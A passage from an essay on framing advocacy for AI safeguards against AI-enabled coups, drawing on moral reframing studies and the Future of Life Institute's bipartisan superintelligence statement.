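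Moral reframing connects a message to values the audience already holds, instead of removing politics from it. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2013) had people read arguments for protecting the environment. One was about preventing harm, which liberals emphasise, and another was about keeping nature pure, which appeals more to conservatives. Conservatives who read the purity argument had environmental attitudes close to those of liberals. Feinberg and Willer (2015) found similar effects on other issues. Conservatives supported universal health care more when the argument was about purity, and liberals supported military spending more when it was about fairness.

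Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer (2023) later tested the technique using a fictional presidential candidate with progressive economic policies. Their two studies included more than 4,000 people in total, and one used a nationally representative sample. Conservatives and moderates supported the candidate more when he explained his policies in terms of family, patriotism and respect for tradition than when he talked about equality and social justice.

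Advocates could do the same with AI that follows the law. They could present it to conservatives as loyalty to the Constitution and to progressives as protection for people whom a government might persecute. Neither version has to name a villain, so moral reframing and actor-neutral framing are compatible. People who see both versions may decide that the advocates are telling each audience what it wants to hear. Advocates could reduce that risk by asking for the same law in both.

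None of these experiments used a message about AI-enabled coups, and most measured opinions soon after people read something, so they can't show whether actor-neutral framing works for this subject or whether its effects last. The polls on Anthropic and the Pentagon suggest that people may take cues from their party, but they didn't test this. Researchers could show randomly assigned groups the same summary of Forethought's report with an unnamed president, Trump or a Democrat as the culprit, then ask whether they would support the safeguards under every future president. Naming Trump might gain more supporters among Democrats than it lost among Republicans, in which case advocates would have to choose between a larger coalition and a more balanced one.

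### A statement that both sides signed

The clearest example of actor-neutral framing is a short statement on superintelligence published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement itself did not blame any party, company or country.

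Its signatories included Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Obama and Biden. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Concern about concentrated power was only one of their possible motives, since the institute also mentioned human extinction, lost jobs and national security in its introduction, along with the loss of freedom and control.

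A public figure risks little by signing a statement, and the frontier labs continued to develop more capable models. Almost a year later, two progressives, Sanders and Casar, brought the idea of a ban to Congress. Nobody has shown that the statement led to their bill, but the bill had to specify who would enforce the ban, which the statement had left open. Bannon and Rice would probably disagree about which president to trust to run the new department that Sanders and Casar proposed.
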